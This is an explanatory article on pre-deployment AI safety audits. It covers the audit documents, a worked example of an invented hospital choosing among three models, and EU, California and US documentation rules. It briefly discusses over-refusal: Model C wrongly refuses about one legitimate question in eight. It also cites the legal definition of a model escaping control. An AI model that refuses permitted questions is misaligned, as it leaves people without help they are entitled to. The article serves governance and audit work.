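# Pre-deployment AI safety audit documents: executive summaries, risk registers, guardrail frameworks and model comparison matrices

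## What is a pre-deployment safety audit, and who relies on its documents?

A pre-deployment safety audit is a structured check of an AI system before release. It assesses whether the system's risks are known, controlled and acceptable against stated criteria. The developer's own staff, a prospective buyer or an outside organisation may carry it out. According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

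Most of the written record is in four documents. The executive summary gives the main findings and remaining risks to the people who decide on release. The risk register is a maintained list of identified risks, with each one's severity, likelihood, owner, mitigations and status. The guardrail framework maps each risk to its guardrails, which are measures that prevent, block or detect harmful behaviour or use of a model, such as refusal training, filters or access rules. It also records each guardrail's specification, tests, owner and monitoring. The model comparison matrix is a table comparing several models on the same measures. All four documents usually draw on a system card, the report a developer publishes about a model when releasing it.

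### What the auditor examines

*Auditing large language models* (2023) proposes separate audits for the organisation that develops a model, the model itself and the products built on it. A governance audit covers the developer's procedures, lines of accountability and quality management. A model audit covers capabilities and limitations after initial training, before anyone adapts the model to a particular use. An application audit covers the finished product's intended function, legal compliance and effects over time. The audits are separate because developers of general-purpose models have limited information about where people will use them, so a model audit cannot establish whether a given product is safe, and an application audit comes too late to change where the training data came from.

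In a hypothetical case, a hospital group wants an assistant that answers patients' questions about their medicines, and it must choose among three models from outside developers. A model audit can measure how often each model gets general facts about drugs wrong. The finished assistant will also include the group's instructions, its list of approved medicines and a filter on replies, and a fault in any of these could hurt a patient even if the model performs well. An auditor of the hospital group itself would ask who can take the assistant offline at night and how that person would learn of a problem.

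Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that audits should cover the whole organisation. They use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of testing one component and treating the result as a finding about overall risk. A model that a company never releases can still do harm, for example if someone steals it. They also point out that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if that model has been audited too, which matters to the hospital group. They found that at the end of 2025 outside assessors looked mainly at technical systems, often only at models, and seldom at safety culture or governance.

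### Audits, evaluations, red teams and certificates

An evaluation is a test or set of tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Suppose a developer reports that its model scored below the danger threshold on a test of knowledge about pathogens. An auditor treats that score as one piece of evidence and asks whether the test measures the ability to make a weapon or only general microbiology, whether a second run gives the same score, and whether the score supports the developer's conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes such checks in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) and notes that re-running a test can expose scoring biases or a surprising sensitivity to small changes in prompt wording.

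In a red-team exercise, testers play the attacker and try to get around a system's safeguards. They can find failures that a checklist would miss, but someone still has to judge how much each failure matters and whether to release the system anyway. A clean result is also hard to interpret because, as Brundage and colleagues note, the effectiveness of red-teaming depends on the testers' skill.

An audit judges a system against criteria. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) distinguishes audits from risk and impact assessments on this basis, and requires an effective external audit to reach an outcome, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on. Some definitions are looser. *Auditing large language models* counts both "compliance audits" against a fixed standard and "risk audits", in which the auditor asks open-ended questions about how a system works. The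 looser usage is reasonable for a technology whose standards are still unsettled, but if nobody has fixed the criteria beforehand, a reader cannot tell whether the findings are favourable.

Certification formally attests that a system or organisation meets a set standard, typically on the basis of external audits. There is a shortage of such standards for the most capable models. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum reported a lack of technical standards for evaluating these models' capabilities, and said this made assessors' results hard to compare. Certificates can also become outdated quickly, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions no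 longer apply.

### First, second and third parties

Audits are usually classified by the relationship between the auditor and the organisation being audited. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the international standards body ISO, defines a first-party audit as an internal one. A second-party audit is conducted by an organisation on its supplier, or by another interested outsider. Third-party audits include certification audits and those required by a law or regulator. In the invented hospital case, the model developer's own audit team is the first party, the hospital group examining that developer is the second, and a certification body would be a third.

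Writers on AI do not keep to this scheme. Their main disagreement is over the most common arrangement, in which the developer hires and pays a consultancy. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes this as a second-party audit because the consultancy is under contract. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the consultancy an "external" auditor and reserves "third-party" for those the audited organisation did not hire, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that others would call the same consultancy a third party, and that the work of journalists and academics is not conventionally considered auditing. Readers therefore need to know who chose and paid the auditor before they can interpret the words "third-party audit" on a cover page.

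The distinction matters because auditors with more access tend to have less credibility. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) observes that internal auditors can inspect training data and intermediate versions of a model, while outsiders often see only its outputs. But internal auditors share an interest with their employer, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that outsiders and the general public do not regard their audits as credible. In one attempt to combine access with credibility, OpenAI announced a programme of "embedded assessors" from four outside organisations in November 2026. Critics told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such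 work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

### Risk before and after safeguards

Most of these documents use risk terms that are much older than AI. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI risk framework that the US standards institute is now revising, defines risk as an event's likelihood combined with the size of its consequences. A frequent small harm and a rare catastrophe can therefore both rank as serious.

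For example, a family with a two-year-old moves into a house with an unfenced garden pond. The child could easily reach the water and might drown. This is the inherent risk, meaning the risk before any mitigations are counted. The parents then put up a fence with a self-closing gate, which makes the child much less likely to reach the water, though drowning would be just as terrible. The risk that remains, because a guest could prop the gate open or the latch could rust, is the residual risk. (A steel grid just below the surface would reduce the severity instead, by making a fall less harmful.) Risk tolerance is the level of residual risk that the responsible people have agreed in advance to accept. If the parents had agreed to accept only a pond that no child could fall into, the fence is not enough, and they should fill the pond in.

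The words "in advance" matter because parents who have just paid for a fence will be inclined to find it sufficient. A developer with a launch date is in the same position. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a product ships on time.

NIST treats the acceptable level of risk as specific to the application and the organisation, and does not prescribe one. Two hospital groups could therefore agree on the residual risk of the same assistant and still reach opposite decisions without either having misread the evidence. Where risk is unacceptable, NIST says development and deployment should stop until people can manage it. It also says that documenting residual risk makes the provider think through what release would mean and warns the people who will bear that risk.

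### Where the documents came from

The system card grew out of the model card, a much shorter document. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a short account of its intended use and its measured performance across different conditions and groups of people. They argued that existing documentation, where developers supplied any, gave users little help in judging whether a model suited their purpose. They intended each card to be one to two pages long and wrote two samples, one for a model that detected smiles in photographs and one for a model that detected toxic comments. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists the original card's nine sections: basic model details, intended uses, the factors behind the measurements, metrics, training data, evaluation data, numerical results, ethical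 considerations, and caveats and advice.

A model card describes a model; it does not decide anything. The procedure for deciding came two years later from Raji and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the model card. External audits at that time tended to happen after release, when a system might already have harmed people. Their alternative was an internal audit before launch, a process they called "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", in five stages that each left documents behind:

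- **Scoping** produced an ethical review of the proposed use and an assessment of its social impact.
- **Mapping** produced a record of who was involved, interviews with the people building the system, and the start of a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering for listing how a design could fail and what would follow.
- **Artifact collection** gathered the existing paperwork, model cards included, against a checklist.
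- **Testing** produced the results of adversarial tests and a chart that ranked each risk by likelihood and severity.
- **Reflection** produced a mitigation plan, a file of the system's design history and a summary report.

The chart resembles a small risk register, the mitigation plan is a forerunner of the guardrail framework, and the summary report still has the same name and purpose. Only the comparison matrix has no counterpart among the five stages, because the auditors were assessing a single product. The framework also shows how the documents depend on each other. Auditors estimated likelihood from the failures they saw in testing, but took severity from the impact assessment and the interviews, so weak interviews would distort the chart however good the tests were.

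Raji and colleagues tried the procedure on two imaginary clients. One wanted a smile detector to trigger the camera in a photo booth. After the audit, that project could go ahead if the detector was retrained on more varied faces and users were asked to opt in. The other client wanted a tool to screen for child abuse. That audit might end in delay or cancellation, because a missed case could mean a child's death and a false alarm could break up a family.

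System cards have since become longer than both of their predecessors. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) counts 6 pages of assessment in Anthropic's June 2024 card for Claude 3.5 and more than 200 in its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. The joint card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, published between those two, had 120 pages, nearly three times as many as the card before it, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *System Card*. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted 36 pages on frontier risks in the joint card, 29 on alignment, about 10 on other safety evaluations, and 2 on evaluations by outsiders.

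The documents have grown longer without adopting a common structure. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined the documentation of five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found 947 different section names. Anyone comparing two developers on the same point may first have to work out what each calls it.

### Who reads them, and what they decide

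The first reader is the release committee, the group inside a company that decides whether to release a system, delay it, release it with restrictions or never release it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, staff at its member companies typically start by testing whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. If it has, they apply mitigations and measure how well these work. The company then decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. A committee at the invented hospital group would have to make the same final decision about its assistant, with far less knowledge of the model.

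A board of directors seldom rules on a single model, but it has to decide whether to trust management's handling of risk, and it can't judge that from management's account alone. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) gives internal audit the job of checking the work of the company's risk managers and reporting to the board independently of them. The paper advised AI research labs to "bring internal audit to AI", which implies that many had no internal audit function.

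Regulators need to decide whether a company has met its legal duties and whether to intervene. Some laws already assign part of this checking to auditors. New York City's Local Law 144, which *Auditing large language models* cites, requires independent audits of companies that use AI to inform employment decisions.

The customer decides whether to buy, and for which uses. The hospital group could test all three models itself, but few hospitals employ people who can do that well. Brundage and colleagues argue that a shared independent audit would spare each buyer the expense and, if a patient were harmed, help the buyer show that it had taken reasonable care. They make a similar argument about insurers, who must decide whether to cover a system, at what price and with which exclusions. Some insurers now exclude AI-related harm altogether because they have too little data to price it. Both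 arguments are forecasts, since Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI auditing in its full sense does not exist yet. They also propose giving the full audit report to boards, executives and some regulators, while everyone else might get a redacted or summarised version. This proposal is in tension with both arguments, because the hospital and its insurer would then decide with less information than the developer's board had.

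Outside researchers have only the public version to work from, and they use it to decide which of a developer's claims to believe and which to test themselves. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers assessed how transparent the reporting was and how much of it an outsider could verify, but did not evaluate the models themselves.

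## What does a complete set of audit documents contain?

A complete set contains nine documents, listed here in the order an auditor produces them: a scope and system description, a test plan, an evidence log, the risk register, the guardrail framework, the comparison matrix, the findings with a remediation plan, the executive summary and a signed decision. Organisations merge and rename these documents, and a small audit might fit all nine into a single file, which is fine as long as the contents are there. The risk register, guardrail framework, comparison matrix and executive summary all depend on other records, so a gap early in the set usually leads to an unsupported statement later.

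### The hospital example in figures

The hospital group from the previous section is considering three models for its medicines assistant, Model A, Model B and Model C. Its testers ask each model 500 questions about doses, and its pharmacists mark an answer as dangerous if following it could seriously harm a patient. The testers also measure how often each model refuses a question it should answer. The hospital group and all of these figures are invented.

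| Model | Dangerous answers out of 500 | Rate of dangerous answers | Proper questions wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2% | 3% |
| B | 15 | 3% | 2% |
| C | 5 | 1% | 12% |

The group expects patients to ask 100,000 dosing questions a year. If those questions resemble the test questions, and nothing stops a bad answer from reaching the patient, Model A would give about 2,000 dangerous answers a year, Model B about 3,000 and Model C about 1,000. Model C would give the fewest dangerous answers, but it refuses to answer roughly one legitimate question in eight, and a patient who gets no answer at ten at night may guess.

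### Scope, test plan and evidence log

The scope and system description must identify what the auditor examined: the model version, the software and instructions around it, and the intended users and uses. It must also list what the auditor left out. Brundage and colleagues want a reason for every exclusion, such as a shortage of resources, a risk that does not apply or a refusal of access. If the hospital's testers asked only about adult doses and the scope omits that fact, a ward manager will reasonably assume that the results cover children too. Without a description of the system, nobody can check later that the assistant on the hospital's website is the one the testers examined.

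A refusal of access can make a system look better than it is, because auditors can't find problems in incident reports they never see. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a four-level overall grade. The first level is inadequate access to perform the evaluation, and the other three, which require access, range from falling short of baseline industry expectations to meeting best practice. The grade therefore shows when a company has withheld its records. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as auditors in other fields already do.

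The test plan fixes what the auditor will measure, and how, before there are any results. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to write down why they are testing, define precisely what they will measure and state what they exclude. They should then decide which questions to use, how to word the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its replies.

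Without a plan, testers can change their criteria to suit the results without noticing. If the hospital's pharmacists defined "dangerous" only after reading the answers, a team that already preferred Model A could persuade itself that five of the ten dangerous answers were merely unhelpful. Model A's rate of dangerous answers would then be 1%, the same as Model C's. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues recommend preregistration, in which auditors record their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results.

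The plan should also set some test questions aside for the final measurement. Evaluators often adjust prompts and settings until a model performs well. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers doing this on the same questions that produce the final score to be among the most common and consequential mistakes. Its rule of thumb is to use 70–80% of the questions for adjustment and keep 20–30% for the final score. If the hospital had rewritten its instructions until Model A did well on the 500 questions, the 2% would be a poor guide to how the model performs on other questions.

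The evidence log is the raw record of the testing. It holds every question and answer, the graders' verdicts, the model version, the version of the test code, the settings, and the name of the company that ran the model. The company's name matters because, according to the same guidance, a model can have materially different capabilities depending on which company runs it. Each log also needs a tag for its purpose, so that a debugging run is not reported as a final test.

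Some audits in forensic science lack an adequate public log. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines audit reports on software that laboratories use to interpret DNA samples. The reports described the amount of DNA and the mixture proportions in the test samples as "varying", without giving the ranges. According to one report, all comparisons had come out as expected, but outsiders, such as a defence lawyer who doubts the software, had no data with which to check this. The relevant standard requires laboratories to document their audits, but its wording on making those documents useful to outsiders is not mandatory.

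### Register, guardrails and matrix

The risk register turns test results into risks and gives each one a severity, a likelihood and an owner. For example, Model A's ten dangerous answers become the risk that a patient takes a harmful dose on the assistant's advice. The register must also cover risks that no test has measured, including the failure of the tests themselves. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) gives a sample register with five entries, one of which is that an evaluation fails to identify a dangerous capability. The paper also uses the register to direct auditors' time to the areas where residual risk is highest. Without a register, auditors may look wherever testing is easiest, and a known problem can stay unfixed because everyone assumes someone else is responsible for it.

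The guardrail framework records what the organisation has done about each risk and how well those measures work. It should stay separate from the tests of the bare model, just as developers in the Frontier Model Forum assess capabilities and mitigations in separate steps. If few dangerous answers reach patients, a combined record would not show whether the model rarely produces them or a filter is catching them. If a filter is catching them, a technician who switches it off for maintenance exposes patients to those answers.

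Published documents are often weak on safeguards and residual risk. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) proposes a 100-point scheme for scoring developers' public safety claims and gives this area the most weight, 18 points, because many claims fail there. In a poor document, the developer lists its safeguards as product features and never shows how they change the risk. The weights are one author's judgement, but the same criticism would apply to a hospital that wrote "all replies pass through a filter" without showing how the filter changes the risk.

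When there is a choice of models, the comparison matrix must use measurements taken under the same conditions for each. Without a matrix, the hospital's committee would have to compare three developers' system cards, each with its own tests and definitions. A matrix can also be too narrow: if it listed only dangerous answers, the committee would choose Model C, and nobody would notice the model's refusals until patients complained.

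### Findings, summary and signed decision

A finding compares the evidence with a criterion and explains the difference. The remediation plan sets out the fix, who must make it, when it is due and how the auditor will confirm it. Without a plan, the audit proves only that the organisation knew about the problem. The hospital's auditor might find that nobody has tested the reply filter on brand names, and require the head of pharmacy to arrange a test before launch.

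Kim and colleagues derive their recommendations from a rubric with four levels of maturity, and each recommendation describes the next level up. At the next visit, the assessor checks whether the organisation has acted on the recommendations and, if not, looks for what prevented it. Kim and colleagues tried the method on a document-tagging tool that a large company had already retired and on a tool for allocating housing assistance that a public agency was still testing. The trials suggest that the method can find problems. It is not known whether its recommendations improve a system, because finding out would take a study over several years.

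The audited company should have a chance to answer before the findings become final. Brundage and colleagues would let it correct factual errors and supply missing context, and would put its responses in the record where appropriate, so that readers can see what it objected to and how the auditors dealt with the objection. They propose that the finished audit report contain:

- the scope, with any exclusions and the reasons for them;
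- a statement of the assurance level, which indicates how much confidence the conclusions deserve;
- the auditor's overall conclusions, with any reservations;
- the reasoning behind each conclusion;
- recommendations for fixing the problems;
- detailed documentation of the analysis, except where this would breach confidentiality or compromise the audit.

The reasoning must be detailed enough that another auditor with the unredacted report and the same access could repeat the key steps, except for any techniques unique to the first auditor, and reach similar conclusions. It also helps readers disagree usefully. If the auditor concludes that Model A is acceptable with a filter, a sceptical doctor on the committee needs to know whether to dispute the filter's test results or the amount of risk the group has agreed to accept.

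The executive summary must state the main findings, the remaining risks and anything left out of the audit that could change the decision. Without a summary, committee members pick their own extracts from a file that may run to hundreds of pages, and two of them can vote on the same release after reading different evidence.

The set should end with two signatures. The auditor signs an opinion on the evidence, and the person with authority over the release signs the decision, including the residual risk accepted and any conditions. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) allows AI systems to generate hypotheses and evidence for an audit but reserves the opinion for a named human who has the authority to withhold it. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings. They add that signatures in AI audits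 could also help prevent a lead auditor from serving as a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. If the release decision is unsigned and a patient is later harmed, the hospital may be unable to establish who accepted the risk or what that person knew.

### Following a sentence back to its evidence

Traceability means that a reader can follow any statement in the summary to its evidence. Suppose the hospital's summary states that, with the reply filter on, the risk of dangerous dosing advice from Model A is within the group's risk tolerance. That sentence should cite the register entry for harmful doses, which gives the risk with and without the filter. The entry should cite the filter's test in the guardrail framework. From the test record, the reader should be able to open the evidence log at one of the ten dangerous answers and see the question, the model's reply, the pharmacist's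 verdict and whether the filter stopped the reply.

If any link in this chain is missing, the reader has to take a claim on trust. For example, if the register entry does not lead to a filter test, the drop from inherent to residual risk may be based only on hope about how well the filter works. Auditors should also follow the chain in the other direction, starting from each of the ten dangerous answers and checking that the register accounts for it, because a summary can omit the worst result even when every sentence in it is traceable.

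Published test scores rarely allow even the last step. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a tool that attaches a path to every score, tracing it to its source. One example is the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The path shows that this is its accuracy on a particular version, MATH-500, in results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Someone who saw only the headline could mistake it for a score on the whole benchmark.

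They then applied the tool to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the public record lacked at least one setting needed to re-run the test, usually the limit on reply length or the setting that controls randomness. On 180 pairings of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers supplied none of the basic settings and outsiders supplied 16.6% of them on average.

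Readers usually can't check a score against a second source either. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of pairings. In the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold just over half the time. These findings cover only public reporting, and a developer may well keep complete logs in-house, but a buyer like the hospital group sees only what the developer publishes or agrees to show it.

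A document with good references can still rest on poor evidence. Samadi scores a document's quality separately from confidence in its evidence, because a carefully structured report can depend on test results that outsiders are not allowed to see.

### When a finding lapses

A requirement that audit findings expire needs a procedure to enforce it. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certification list the conditions it rests on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how users reach the system, along with the changes large enough to require a new evaluation. Someone would keep a current record of these conditions, and when one changed materially, the certification would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed it. A fixed expiry date is a simpler alternative.

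In the hospital case, Model A's 2% result applies only to one version of the model, one set of instructions, one list of medicines and adult patients. If the developer replaces that version in March, the result no longer applies. The new version may well be safer, but the group must test it on the 500 questions before relying on a figure again.

Different conditions change at different speeds, so Brundage and colleagues would vary how often auditors check them. A company's governance and safety culture might need a deep assessment once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Automated monitoring would continuously check for drift in the system's behaviour and configuration. Aviation rules already require an organisation to seek an amendment to its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

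Defining a material change is much harder. Financial auditors have thresholds of materiality, but AI auditors have not agreed on any, and AI systems change more often and sometimes more subtly than other regulated products. If every edit to the hospital's instructions voided the audit, staff would have a reason to stop making improvements or stop reporting them. But if only a new model version counted, the certificate would stay in force even after a careless line in the instructions, which could double the rate of dangerous answers. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the question is open and, for now, ask companies to warn auditors of upcoming changes and auditors not to overreact to them.

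### What published reports leave out

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this context real reports supply. They surveyed 25 earlier papers and drew up a checklist, called an audit card. Auditors are expected to justify their methods, state their assumptions and limitations throughout, and cover six subjects: who they are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. Many of the questions are practical, such as whether the timetable allowed for thorough testing and what changes to the system would make the results obsolete.

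They then read 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, dating from 2023 to early 2025, by developers and outside organisations. They scored each item on the card 0 if it was absent, 1 if the coverage was minimal and 2 if it was comprehensive. They judged only the reporting, so a report that admitted to having had no review, and justified this, could earn full marks for that item even if the testing was poor. The average score was 0.86.

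| Information in the report | Reports that gave it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 18 |
| Assumptions | 12 |
| Auditors' expertise | 12 |
| Auditors' access and resources | 7 |
| A route for public feedback and corrections | 5 |
| Peer review or quality assurance before publication | 4 |
| Auditors' background | 3 |
| Selection of auditors, conflicts of interest or contracts | 3 |
| What would make the results obsolete | 0 |

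The count of three for selection and conflicts of interest is generous, because those reports mostly described the contracts of people whose performance served as a human baseline in the tests and contained little about the auditors. The count of zero is more serious, because none of the 20 reports gave readers a way to tell when its results no longer applied. Practice also varied within a single company: four Google DeepMind documents had averages between 0.56 and 1.44.

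The sample is small and the scoring is coarse. System cards have also grown much longer since early 2025, so some of these gaps may have closed. An evaluation developer at an AI company told Staufer and colleagues that reports omit details about the evaluators partly for lack of time and partly because their writers think the technical details are sufficient proof of quality. Outside pressure was also weak, since only 2 of the 21 laws, standards and company policies they checked called for disclosure of the auditors' access and resources. Filling in the card also takes time from auditors who often have too little for the testing itself.

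For a buyer, the auditor's access and resources may be the worst details to leave out. A finding of no serious fault in Model B should fairly reassure the hospital group if the auditor had six weeks with a version without safeguards, but much less if the auditor had two days with the public version.

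## What do laws, standards and company policies require to be written down?

None of the main laws, standards and company policies requires all nine documents by name, but each requires some of their contents. They differ most in who must write the record and who may read it. The table is current as of December 2026, except for the OpenAI and Google DeepMind entries, which describe those companies' policies as of November 2025.

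| Rules | Who writes | What they write | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Risk management records, technical documentation, logs | Before sale, starting in December 2027 or August 2028 | Regulators; buyers get instructions for use |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Developers of the most advanced models, if they sign | Model Report | By release, then usually every six months for the top models | The EU's AI Office |
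| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, with more duties for large ones | Safety framework, transparency report, summaries of risk from internal use | Framework reviewed yearly; report by release; summaries usually every three months | The public, except for the summaries |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Developers that volunteer | Not public; the order concerns access to models | Up to 30 days before release | The US government |
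| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation that adopts it | Risk tolerance, test methods, residual risks | Throughout the system's life | The organisation decides |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that adopts it | Risk assessment, risk treatment, internal audit results | At intervals the organisation plans | The organisation and its certifier |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Any organisation that adopts it | Impact assessment | The organisation sets the timing | The organisation decides |
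| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Anthropic | Risk Report | Every three to six months | The public, with redactions |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2 | OpenAI | Capabilities Report, Safeguards Report | Before release | Internal reviewers; the public sees selected results |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Google DeepMind | Safety case | Before release, if a model reaches a danger threshold | Internal reviewers |

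### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and another for the general-purpose models inside many of them. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank to turn the high-risk rules into questions a developer can answer. The provider, roughly the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must run a risk management system, control the quality of its data, prepare detailed technical documentation and keep records while the system is in use. It must give buyers the information they need to use the system, build in human oversight, and ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An auditor would ask for the risk management file, the technical documentation, the logs and the buyers' instructions, and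 check that all four describe the same version of the system.

Most providers don't have to do this yet. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect a week earlier delayed them. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), stand-alone systems for purposes such as hiring and education now have until 2 December 2027. AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device, has until 2 August 2028. If the invented hospital group's assistant counted as a medical device under these rules, the 2028 date would apply.

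The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially listed for this purpose, is legally presumed to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. An auditor checking a system's accuracy or human oversight against the Act would still have little to work from beyond the legal text.

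A buyer takes on these duties if it puts another developer's general-purpose model into a high-risk system, because it is then responsible for the whole system's compliance. Punzi and colleagues argue that the buyer may be unable to get the evidence it needs, because developers keep technical details secret and even an open model's workings can be hard to interpret. Suppose the hospital group adds its own instructions, medicines list and reply filter to Model A, and offers the result to patients as its own product. It could document the filter thoroughly and still have no useful description of Model A's training data. Its auditor should ask for the contract with the developer and check whether it entitles the group to that description and to a warning before the model changes.

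### The EU's Model Report

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are in force, and the EU's Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to comply with them. The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 computing operations. The Code's drafting chairs assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and warned that the threshold could soon cover hundreds of models.

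Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer that signs the Code must write a Model Report before it puts a model on the EU market. The report must contain:

- a description of the model, its versions, its expected uses and the principles it should follow, including its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to it);
- a detailed justification for accepting the systemic risks, including the safety margins;
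- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- an account of how the company decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced the decision;
- all evaluation results that help explain the systemic risks, with the methods, the scoring and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- estimates of each risk, with a comparison between the model with its safeguards on and the model with its capabilities fully drawn out;
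- the safeguards and their limitations;
- any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or a justification for having no outside evaluator.

A developer that follows the Code has to state the conditions under which a conclusion would no longer hold, and update the Model Report if one of them occurs. Staufer and colleagues found no such conditions in any of the 20 reports they read.

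The random samples are useful because a developer choosing its own examples could pick flattering ones. But five is too few to reveal an uncommon fault. Model A gave dangerous answers to 2% of the hospital's dosing questions, so there is about a 90% chance that five random answers would include no dangerous ones. The AI Office, the EU body that receives these reports, can ask for a larger sample, and an auditor should do the same.

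The developer must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report with the reasons for proceeding and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The developer must update the report if its justification is materially weakened, for instance by a serious incident or because the model gains access to new tools. If the developer deliberately makes a change that weakens the justification, it must finish the update before releasing the changed version. Even if nothing has triggered an update, each developer should send a new report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as for a model whose capabilities and behaviour have not changed.

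The developer can publish the report or instead send it to the AI Office through a secure channel, so the hospital group might never see it. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Following the Code does not give a developer the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any harmonised standards for general-purpose models.

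### State and federal rules in the United States

*California SB 53* (2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. It requires more of large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that describes how they set danger thresholds, apply mitigations, use outside assessors, protect unreleased models from theft and respond to incidents. They must review the framework every year and, if they make a material change, publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

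Every covered developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. A smaller company's report needs only basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Either can put this information in a system card.

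A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request. A developer may redact trade secrets and material that could endanger security or public safety from the documents it publishes, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years. An auditor would ask for the unredacted text, the assessments behind the summaries and every dated version of the framework.

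SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Wrong doses from the hospital's assistant would normally fall outside this definition, however many patients they harmed over a year. An SB 53 report can therefore describe how a developer handles bioweapons without giving the hospital group any information about medicines.

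SB 53 has inspired similar rules in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A developer can prepare for several of these regimes at once. For example, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the EU Code but also on SB 53.

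A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but cites one analysis describing the result as licensing in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. An auditor could ask a developer for its correspondence with the government, but would have no public list of required records to check it against.

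### Voluntary standards

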